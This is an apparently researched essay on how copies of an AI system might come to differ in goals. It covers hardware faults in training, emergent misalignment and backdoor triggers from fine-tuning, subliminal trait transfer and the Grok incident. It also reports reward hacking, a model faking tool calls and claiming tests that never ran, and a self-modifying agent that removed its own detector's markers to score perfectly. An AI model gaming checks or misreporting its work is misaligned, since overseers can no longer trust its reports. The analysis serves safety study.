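| Degraded | Sensible answers, with a few more mistakes | Losses of up to 5 points in Huang and colleagues |
| Fluent but false | Well-formed text with bad reasoning | Most faulty answers at low error rates in Wen and colleagues |
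| Collapsed | A crash, broken text or useless predictions | 26 of 500 trials in Liu and Chen |

A copy that gives fluent but false answers could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed. But a copy that makes algebra mistakes isn't working toward anything, so it isn't a goal variant.

### Could a random flip change a goal?

None of these four studies measured goals or values, so the lack of goal variants in their results is weak evidence that flips can't produce them. The closest measure was TruthfulQA, one of the thirteen tasks that Huang and colleagues used, which consists of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. The three models' average score fell from 62.8 to 60.4 per cent under the most damaging kind of fault. That drop was smaller than on some of the other tasks, and it doesn't show whether the models became less truthful or just less competent.

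A random flip could plausibly produce something like the northern bias of copy B in the earlier example of repair jobs. The last layer of a language model gives every possible next token a score, using a separate set of weights for each token. A flip in the weights for "north" might raise that token's score slightly. The copy would then choose the northern workshop in near-ties and otherwise behave normally. But the error would be fixed, so if someone closed the northern workshop's order book, nothing in this mechanism would lead the copy to look for another way to send work there.

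Other copies would be unlikely to share the same random bit flip. If each of a thousand copies of the 2-terabyte file had one random flip, the chance that any two had the same one would be about three in a hundred million. This understates the chance of a shared bias, because different flips can have similar effects. Still, independent faults would be an unlikely source of a faction among the copies.

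Attack research reviewed by Liu and Chen shows that flipping deliberately chosen bits can change a model's behavior while it otherwise seems to work normally. Models that behave differently can therefore be very close to the original, perhaps only one or a few bits away. But finding them took a search, whereas hardware faults flip bits at random.

How much this difference matters depends on how common such flips are, which nobody knows. Suppose one flip in a billion would create a goal variant. The 2-terabyte file would then contain 16,000 suitable bits for an attacker to choose from. At the earlier estimate of 240 random flips a day in unprotected memory, a single running copy would hit one of these bits about once in 11,000 years, and a population of ten thousand copies would produce a variant about every 14 months. Error-correcting memory would repair nearly all of these flips. Random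 flips could still produce a goal variant, so the better argument against treating them as a threat is that each variant would normally be alone and would last only until the next reload.

### Faults during training

Hardware faults are more likely to change a model permanently during training than while the model is running. Any damage from training is already in the master file when developers hash it, so every copy has the same damage and reloading the weights does not remove it.

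In each training step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and the computers calculate the loss, which measures how bad the predictions were. They then calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and adjust the weights slightly. If a fault makes the gradient wrong, the adjustment produces the wrong weights, and the next step starts from them. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that error-correcting memory can't prevent this because it doesn't check calculations.

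Comparing weights across machines may not reveal a hardware fault. In a large training run, many machines hold the same weights, process different text and average their gradients. If a fault corrupts one machine's gradient before averaging, every machine makes the same wrong adjustment, and their weights still match.

These faults happen often enough for companies training large models to notice them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 reports by Meta and Google. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. That is one every nine days, or about one per 400 years of running time on a single GPU. Google estimated that such an event occurred every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. Meta's count includes only faults that interrupted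 training and that engineers traced to this cause. It omits faults that nobody noticed, which are the ones that would end up in the finished model.

### Training on broken machines

Ma and colleagues obtained fifteen machines from a cloud provider, all of which had failed the provider's tests because they produced silent errors. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. Because they had arranged the calculations to give bit-for-bit identical results on any two healthy machines, any difference had to come from the fault.

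The faults varied a lot. In one experiment, the worst machine got about 3 per cent of the values in one type of calculation wrong, while a few made no errors. The errors also came in bursts. To measure their effect on a single training step, the researchers reset the faulty machine's weights to the healthy ones after every step. At worst, the error in the gradient was 5.1 per cent of the size of the correct gradient.

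The researchers then stopped resetting the weights and let the errors accumulate. The loss stayed nearly identical on the healthy and faulty machines, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its model began to drift quickly too. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, although some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues concluded that the faults only triggered the divergence and that the training process then amplified it.

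They also fine-tuned a finished model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning on a healthy machine with the training examples in a different order. On one set of reading questions, the new order changed 6.7 per cent of the model's answers, and all but one of the faulty machines changed no more than that. On a set of mathematics questions, the new order changed 57 per cent of the answers, while most of the faulty machines that changed any answers changed 35 to 42 per cent.

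The exception was a machine on which the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning on the reading questions. The resulting model got none of them right. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the spike corrupting the weights, although in principle a score worse than guessing could also mean that the model knew the answers and avoided them. Similar spikes occurred earlier on other machines, and those models recovered.

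In these experiments, a single faulty machine did all the training. In a run with 1,000 machines, averaging would reduce a 5 per cent error in one machine's gradient to about 0.005 per cent of the total. However, averaging does not protect against the largest errors. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the gradient calculation, the size of the gradient sometimes rose from its normal value of about 2 to as much as 10^19. Training software usually shrinks oversized gradients to a fixed limit. This prevents a huge change to the weights, but the update at that step will still consist almost entirely of error.

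### Which training faults go unnoticed

Altenbernd and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters and injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them. When they tested one bit position at a time, only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the loss. In a further test on the smallest model, the weights moved away from those of an undamaged run in every case, including many in which the loss didn't rise.

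In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied permanent defects, which can corrupt calculations repeatedly throughout training. They used the design of an Nvidia GPU to simulate such defects, recorded the resulting error patterns, and reproduced them on one of sixteen GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76 per cent of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1 per cent of normal. Defects that corrupted at most one in a hundred training steps had no detectable effect on final perplexity.

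With the smaller model, 17 per cent of the runs crashed in float16 and 42 per cent in an 8-bit format. However, 11 per cent of the float16 runs finished with an abnormal perplexity, compared with 0.5 per cent of the 8-bit runs. A developer who wants to avoid hidden damage might therefore prefer the 8-bit format, even though it crashes more often.

In a few runs, the loss looked normal throughout while the weights drifted further and further from those of the undamaged run. Despite their normal-looking loss, the larger models with this drift scored lower than undamaged models on tests of reading and pronoun interpretation.

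A language model's attention mechanism compares two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, to determine how much each token should draw on earlier ones. Xia and colleagues found that faults in these numbers barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end of training. Faults elsewhere in the calculation of the model's predictions often caused bigger jumps that later faded, so a developer who watches only for sudden jumps would miss the more lasting damage.

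The best remedy is to do some of the computation twice. Ma and colleagues tried a check on matrix multiplications that needs less computation, but it didn't detect the faults reliably, and they suggest using a spare set of machines to recompute part of each step. Xia and colleagues calculate the queries and keys twice and monitor the rest with checks that need less computation, which adds between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent to the running time. A singleton that intended to last for millions of years could easily devote more computation to checking.

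### Do different weights mean different goals?

Two models with the same loss and different weights might have different goals, but the difference in weights is poor evidence for it. Consider a tiny network that computes

f(x) = 2 × max(0, x) + 3 × max(0, −x)

A simple network can have two internal units, with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 2 and 3. If the units swap places, the input weights become −1 and 1 and the output weights become 3 and 2. All four weights have changed, but the network gives the same output for every input. Large networks have enormous numbers of such rearrangements. Faults don't usually swap units, but the example shows that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave.

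Equal loss is poor evidence that models have the same goals, because loss is an average over a lot of text. If a model's goal affects only one token in a million, and a changed goal raises the loss on that token from 0.1 to 5, the average loss rises by about 0.000005. In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, the final loss varied by about 0.0004 between runs with no injected faults, which is eighty times as much, so a change in the model's most important decisions could easily be undetectable in the loss.

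The four training studies measured loss, weights, gradients and, in two cases, test scores. They didn't test the models' goals, or whether healthy training runs with different random settings produce models with different goals. Testing this would require giving the finished models choices that reveal their goals.

In the fine-tuning experiments, training on a faulty machine usually changed a model's answers no more than reordering the training examples did. If such small disturbances can change a model's goal, developers already take that risk whenever they reshuffle their data. A hardware fault would add one more source of randomness to a process that already has many. Unlike deliberate fine-tuning, it wouldn't push the model toward any particular goal.

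Even if a fault during training changed the model's goal, every copy of the finished weights file would have the new goal, so the fault would not make the copies differ.

A split could happen if a singleton kept training its copies at separate sites. For example, Palladium's two data centres, "us-west" and "us-east", might start with the same weights and train on the same data in the same order. If the calculations are exactly repeatable, the weights stay identical until a fault occurs at one site. They might then diverge quickly, as happened on the machine that had run without errors for 450 steps. Comparing hashes of the weights after every step would reveal the first difference, and repeating that step on a third machine would show which site was wrong. This check works only while both sites train on the same data.

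## Fine-tuning that changes behaviour beyond the task

Operators also change weights on purpose, for example by fine-tuning a model to make it better at one task, and they want its other behaviour to stay the same. Since 2025, researchers have found many cases in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also began to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025, and *Nature* published their article in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. According to Nature Asia's summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original rarely did. The tuned model also gave misaligned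 answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. One answer was that humanity should be subject to AI, and others contained harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original experiments. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the models broadly misaligned, so learning to write bad code can't be enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request makes the difference, because secretly giving a user insecure code implies malice, while providing it for a lesson doesn't.

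The data used as the teaching control can also cause misalignment. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3 per cent.

Cues of this kind also mattered in the main experiment, where the insecure-code version of GPT-4o went from 20 to 65 per cent misaligned answers when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Betley and colleagues also trained a backdoored version, which learned to write insecure code only after a trigger and became misaligned only when the trigger was present. A later backdoor from the same group needed just 90 bad examples among 3,000 harmless ones. The 90 gave answers that fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all in an unusual format.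 The tuned GPT-4.1 behaved normally until asked to use that format. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, it then gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time and misaligned answers to 11 per cent of the standard questions.

The size of the effect depends on the model. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on the original secure and insecure code. GPT-4o then rated how aligned the models' answers to eight standard questions were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

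| Model | Before tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also cost the two Qwen models 11 and 5 points, so part of their fall probably comes from fine-tuning as such.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were worse affected. In most cases the model had mastered its task before it became misaligned, and stopping the training early avoided the problem while keeping over 90 per cent of the task performance. Operators can therefore often prevent emergent misalignment by watching for it during training. The risk is greatest when they train for longest to get the best coding scores.

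### A direction that training can find

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as sarcasm or a tendency to refuse requests. If they add a multiple of that direction to the activations, the model shows more of the trait in its answers. Much of the research on emergent misalignment looks for a direction of this kind.

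Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that insecure code is not the only training data that causes misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every field produced more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than obviously wrong ones.

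They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and added each one to the original GPT-4o. Ten stood out for making it misaligned. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Subtracting it from the badly tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

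Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. On their account, fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a villainous character because this makes such code more likely and so lowers the training loss. The villain's other habits then become more likely too. Anthropic's persona selection model (2026), as Costa and Vicente describe it, is a similar account, in which later training selects and refines one of these characters as the Assistant. Chen and colleagues (2025) had already found "persona vectors" by comparing a model's activations under an evil system prompt and a kind one, and reported that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along these vectors.

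A very small update can be enough. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to them. For a matrix W with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-1 adapter gives

W′ = W + s · b aᵀ

where a and b are lists of 5,000 numbers and s sets the strength. For an input x, the correction adds s(a·x)b to the matrix's output. It can only push the output along b, and it pushes harder the more x resembles a. All 25 million weights may change, but 10,000 numbers describe the whole change. Turner and colleagues also got models with 14 billion parameters to reach 40 per cent misalignment while 99 per cent of the answers were coherent.

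A bit flip has the same mathematical form, except that a and b each have only one nonzero entry, at a random position. A gradient step moves many weights together, each in the direction that reduces the loss. Suppose all 25 million weights change by the same tiny amount, and each change alone would shift the activations equally far towards or away from the villain. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about √25,000,000 = 5,000 times one shift. If all the signs agree, the total is 25 million times one shift, which is 5,000 times as large. A single flip in a high exponent bit can change a weight enormously, but it isn't directed towards any particular behaviour, and in the fault-injection experiments such flips mostly damaged the model's ability to answer.

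These experiments trained models to write insecure code or give bad advice, not to act as villains, but a move towards a villainous character seems to have been an easy way to meet the objective. Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they rewarded wrong answers using reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a version of the model that learned the narrow task just as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. This is compatible with the success of early stopping, because early stopping gives up a little task performance.

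### A stable goal or erratic answers?

A misalignment rate of 20 per cent means that every copy of the fine-tuned model tends to answer badly about a fifth of the time, not that a fifth of the copies are misaligned. If an operator puts one question to a thousand copies, about 200 will answer badly, and the next question will get bad answers from a different 200.

A rival also has to stick to its plan. If a plan needs ten hostile steps, and each step independently has a 20 per cent chance of being hostile, a copy will complete the plan about once in ten million attempts. Independence is doubtful, though, because a copy's earlier steps stay in its context, and a hostile start may make the next hostile step more likely. In the extreme case, the first step determines the rest, and the copy completes the plan one time in five. The standard questions can't distinguish these cases because each question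 starts a new conversation.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether the misaligned character is consistent. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six bad datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like a clearly aligned AI system or a clearly misaligned one. The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports picked the misaligned system in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice picked the aligned system every time, although they gave many harmful answers.

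When the insecure-code model had to choose between an answer it had given and a substitute, it picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time if that answer was harmless and 14 per cent of the time if it was harmful. A model with a secret goal might deny its harmful answers in this way, so the test can't rule out such a goal. But a preliminary look at the activations found nearly unrelated directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description, which fits a loose collection of habits better than a secret goal. The answers of all six models also varied between attempts at the same question, and the worst of ten attempts was harmful much more often than a single attempt.

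Costa and Vicente measured this instability more directly. They had each model play 100 characters and answer a moral questionnaire ten times as each. Their measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code and 60 per cent after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. The largest swings were more specific to insecure code. GPT-4o's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, varied by at least four points for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question after training on insecure code, for 2 after training on secure code and for none before training on either. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a test of general knowledge. By the coherence test, they were competent enough to be goal variants but lacked a steady goal.

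In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how similar each test prompt was to the bad training data. The less similar the prompt, the less evil the answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across twelve settings. Models that were only told to be evil in a system prompt showed no such general pattern. Changing the format of the training data from bad advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by about half.

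Li and colleagues also tested whether models trained on different data share one misaligned direction, as earlier work had found. In one OLMo model, the direction produced by training on bad medical advice was almost unrelated to the one produced by training on insecure code, with a cosine similarity of −0.04, where 1 would mean identical. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, when it should have lowered the rate if the two had a common cause.

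Wang and colleagues can reply that the toxic persona feature they identified was active in every misaligned model they examined, including the ones trained on code. They also found that different data produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, so models can share a feature even when the data strongly affects how they behave. Li and colleagues have the better evidence on whether a copy has one aim across all its work, which is the point that matters for defection. A copy does not have such an aim if its hostility fades as its work becomes less like its training data.

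### Cheating during training

Developers are unlikely to train a model on insecure code deliberately, so reward hacking is a more realistic cause of behaviour changes beyond the task. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores each attempt at a task, and the model being trained may learn to get a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the tests its code has to pass.

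In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat like this in a realistic version of the company's own training. Dubiński and colleagues report that the models became misaligned more widely. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. For a singleton, misalignment in agent work would be worse than misalignment in chat, since its copies would spend their time acting as agents.

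OpenAI's version of the experiment gave a weaker result. Wang and colleagues studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80 per cent of its programming tasks. It scored 0 per cent on their main misalignment test. But it was more likely than a model trained under a stricter grader to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks when doing so helped with its task. The standard questions would not have revealed a problem in this model, or in Anthropic's after its safety training.

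One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking the tests is allowed, so that doing so no longer implies a bad character. The reasoning is the same as in the teaching control. In the Anthropic study, this cut misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues found a side effect in their own experiments, where they repeated the Hitler training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models seldom or never named themselves as Hitler without the instruction, but they did so almost every time it reappeared. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes had the same effect. The side effect was weaker when a model trained on answers it had generated itself or on answers that included reasoning, and Anthropic's method has both features.

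### Traits that pass from copy to copy

A fine-tuned copy can pass on a trait without anyone copying its weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes it, the student acquired the trait from this unrelated data as long as the two models shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

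They also gave a mathematical reason. In a simplified version, the student starts with the weights that the teacher had before it acquired the trait. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher the trait, and let J record how strongly each output on the training data responds to each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

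η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. Multiplying this by Δ shows how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. The result is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's trait, or at worst neither towards nor away from it, whatever the training data are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee is gone.

Researchers disagree about whether shared starting weights are necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they are, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran a much larger set of comparisons and did find some transfer between different models. They counted how often a student came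 to favour the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group did. These are their results for small models from the Pythia family:

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
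| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A one-point gain means the probability of naming the animal rose by one percentage point. With OLMo models, sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage, but transfer was again by far the strongest between identical models. So a common base isn't necessary for transfer, though it helps a great deal.

Copies of an AI system share a base model by definition, which makes them the most favourable case for this kind of transfer. If a singleton regularly retrained its copies on one another's work, one changed copy could influence thousands of others, and an inspector who read the training data might find only harmless numbers. Scrambling the data might not help much. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, and 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer survived in the Pythia models.

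Transfer of this kind requires training, so a copy with frozen weights can't pick up a trait in this way by reading another copy's output. The trait may also change during transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up a related trait, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that a student of an owl-loving teacher may have acquired the concept of owls without the preference for them. Most of these experiments concern favourite animals and similar tastes, and a goal complicated enough for copies to organise a rebellion around it might not transfer intact.

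### How well retraining removes it

At first, emergent misalignment seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on insecure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. Later work cited in *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reversed the misalignment even with general-knowledge questions, and found that capability recovered along with alignment.

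Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model almost at once, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They used only one base model, but their result is a good reason to distrust apparent realignment that nobody has tested for incidental differences in the data, such as answer length.

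Training meant to correct misalignment can also hide it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the original training data, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned. At that rate, 10,000 copies answering one such prompt each would still give about 41 misaligned answers.

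Mixing good and bad data from the start hid more of the misalignment. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o seemed aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned after the Python prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

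Someone who doesn't know what the bad data looked like is unlikely to ask about fishing trips. The toxic persona may offer another way to detect the problem, because it became noticeably more active after training on data with only 5 per cent bad examples, when the misalignment score was still 0. Given the doubts about a shared direction, it may not reveal every kind of bad training.

Hidden triggers could make even copies with identical weights behave differently. Suppose every copy in a singleton misbehaves when it gets a Python prompt. The copies that write software would get such prompts all day, while the copies that assign repair jobs never would. Only the software-writing copies would then misbehave, although all the copies would behave alike in the same test.

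### One tuned copy or ten thousand

If operators fine-tune copies individually, the copies are likely to vary a lot. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models Dubiński and colleagues trained never called themselves Hitler, while others did so 90 per cent of the time. All the models had the same training data and differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. The choice of data also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5 per cent of a bad dataset produced up to 60 per cent misalignment, while training on another 5 per cent produced only 20 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that fine-tunes can also be misaligned in qualitatively different ways.

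Individual fine-tuning therefore mainly affects *e*, the shift unique to one copy in the earlier formula for a copy's goal, *G* + *d* + *b* + *e*. If a hundred sites each trained a copy on their own records, a few copies might turn out bad, but their goals would be unlikely to match. If the sites all used similar bad data, their copies could shift in similar ways, which would increase *b*.

Central retraining gives every copy the same new weights. If those weights produce a different goal, the whole singleton drifts, or it splits if the operator updates some copies before others. The operator can restore the old version if somebody kept it and notices the problem while the operator is still in control.

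Checksums don't help here either, because a fine-tuned file, like a quantised one, gets its own valid hash. The updated copies don't match the old hash, but that is expected.

Even a comparison with the old version can miss an adapter, since the operator may store it in a separate file and leave the base weights unchanged. The rank-1 adapter described above has 10,000 numbers and takes up 20 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, while the base weight file may take up 2 terabytes. If the operator hashes only the base weight file, copies with and without the adapter have the same hash. Hashing the adapter as well would reveal the difference. A record of who approved the adapter would help to catch sabotage, but it wouldn't reveal unintended changes in behaviour from an adapter that somebody approved because the model wrote better code with it.

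## Scaffolding changes and self-modification

An operator can change how every copy behaves by editing the scaffolding, without new weights or an adapter. People usually make these edits, but some agents now rewrite their own scaffolding, and a few retrain their own weights.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok is a family of language models made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On the social network X, a bot called @grok uses one of these models to reply to posts that mention it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of the bot. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update added outdated instructions to the text the model received. The next day the bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting from users.

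A Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces xAI's statement with the added instructions. Many are harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions and blamed three lines. One told the bot it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to match the tone of the post, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. The bot then prioritized engagement over its usual values and reinforced whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

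xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, 16 hours after the update. It deleted the instructions, simulated the threads in which the bot had misbehaved, and rebuilt the system around the model. None of the remedies it listed involved retraining. It also said that no other service using a Grok model was affected, which is good evidence that the added text mattered.

xAI had an interest in blaming stray code, however, and there may have been other causes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed the bot's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. The new version told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek adds that the model's training probably contributed too.

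No checksum of the weights would have detected the problem during those 16 hours, and neither would a check of the published instructions. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company maintained by hand. A hash of all the standing text that reached the model would have changed with the first reply after the update.

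By most of the five tests, this was a powerful source of variation. A single routine edit changed all of the bot's replies at once and left it fluent. Restarting the bot would not have helped, because the same code would have given the new copy the same instructions. But the bot had no clear goal. If it followed the tone of each thread, copies in different threads would take on different views and have little reason to act together. An instruction to pursue one particular end would have given them a shared goal.

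Scaffolding can also differ between copies by design. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names with different safeguards.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for realistic AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files, and builds up an archive of modified versions. Each round has four steps:

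1. **Choose a parent.** The software picks an agent from the archive. High scores make an agent more likely to be picked, and having many children already makes it less likely. Every agent keeps some chance.
2. **Propose a change.** The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, suggests a new feature, and writes it into its own code. The result is a child agent.
3. **Test the child.** The child attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best performers get a further 140.
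4. **Keep it or discard it.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds of self-modification, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The model's weights stayed frozen throughout. The agents improved because they wrote themselves better editing tools, made several attempts at each task, and used another model to choose the best attempt.

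Keeping weaker agents was useful. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, a bad edit made later improvements harder. When they had the original agent make all the changes, the gains soon tapered off.

The improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during its search, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent. A change to the scaffolding can therefore still have an effect after the model is replaced. If a singleton's scaffolding made its copies work against one another, replacing the model might not fix the problem.

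### A perfect score from a disabled check

Random damage to weights usually has no effect or makes a model less competent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, a language model edits the agents' code for a purpose, and the software discards any agent that can no longer edit code. The remaining agents are competent but may not do what their designers wanted.

Zhang and colleagues found an example in a run meant to make agents more honest. When its context grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one case it reported six passing tests that had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the scaffolding record special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own prose, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points per task, for avoiding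 fake tool calls and then for using real tools throughout.

One agent reached an average score of 1.67 through real improvements, in a lineage that had tried measures such as deleting fake results from the output. Another reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, although it was told not to change the markers. The detector therefore found nothing, even though the fake tool calls remained.

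The edit looked like routine tidying because it replaced the text markers with a neater record of the same tool calls. It may not have been a deliberate trick, since the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, who gamed the score more often when they could see it. But the selection rule favours high-scoring agents as parents regardless of intent, so a harmful edit that raises the score can spread to later agents.

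In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects to some biologists' view that this system is a step towards uncontrolled evolution. Humans chose the benchmarks, which largely determine which agents have offspring, and no agent copies itself outside the experiment. Boudry compares the process to breeding corn and argues that selfishness and a drive for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from many generations of selection without human control.

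He is right that nothing in the experiment rewarded an agent for surviving or resisting its operators. The agents also had no control over how parents were chosen. Even so, selection favors whatever scores well, and the experiment measured honesty badly. Selecting copies on a benchmark that rewards something in conflict with a singleton's goal would be enough to make them work against the singleton, even if they weren't selfish.

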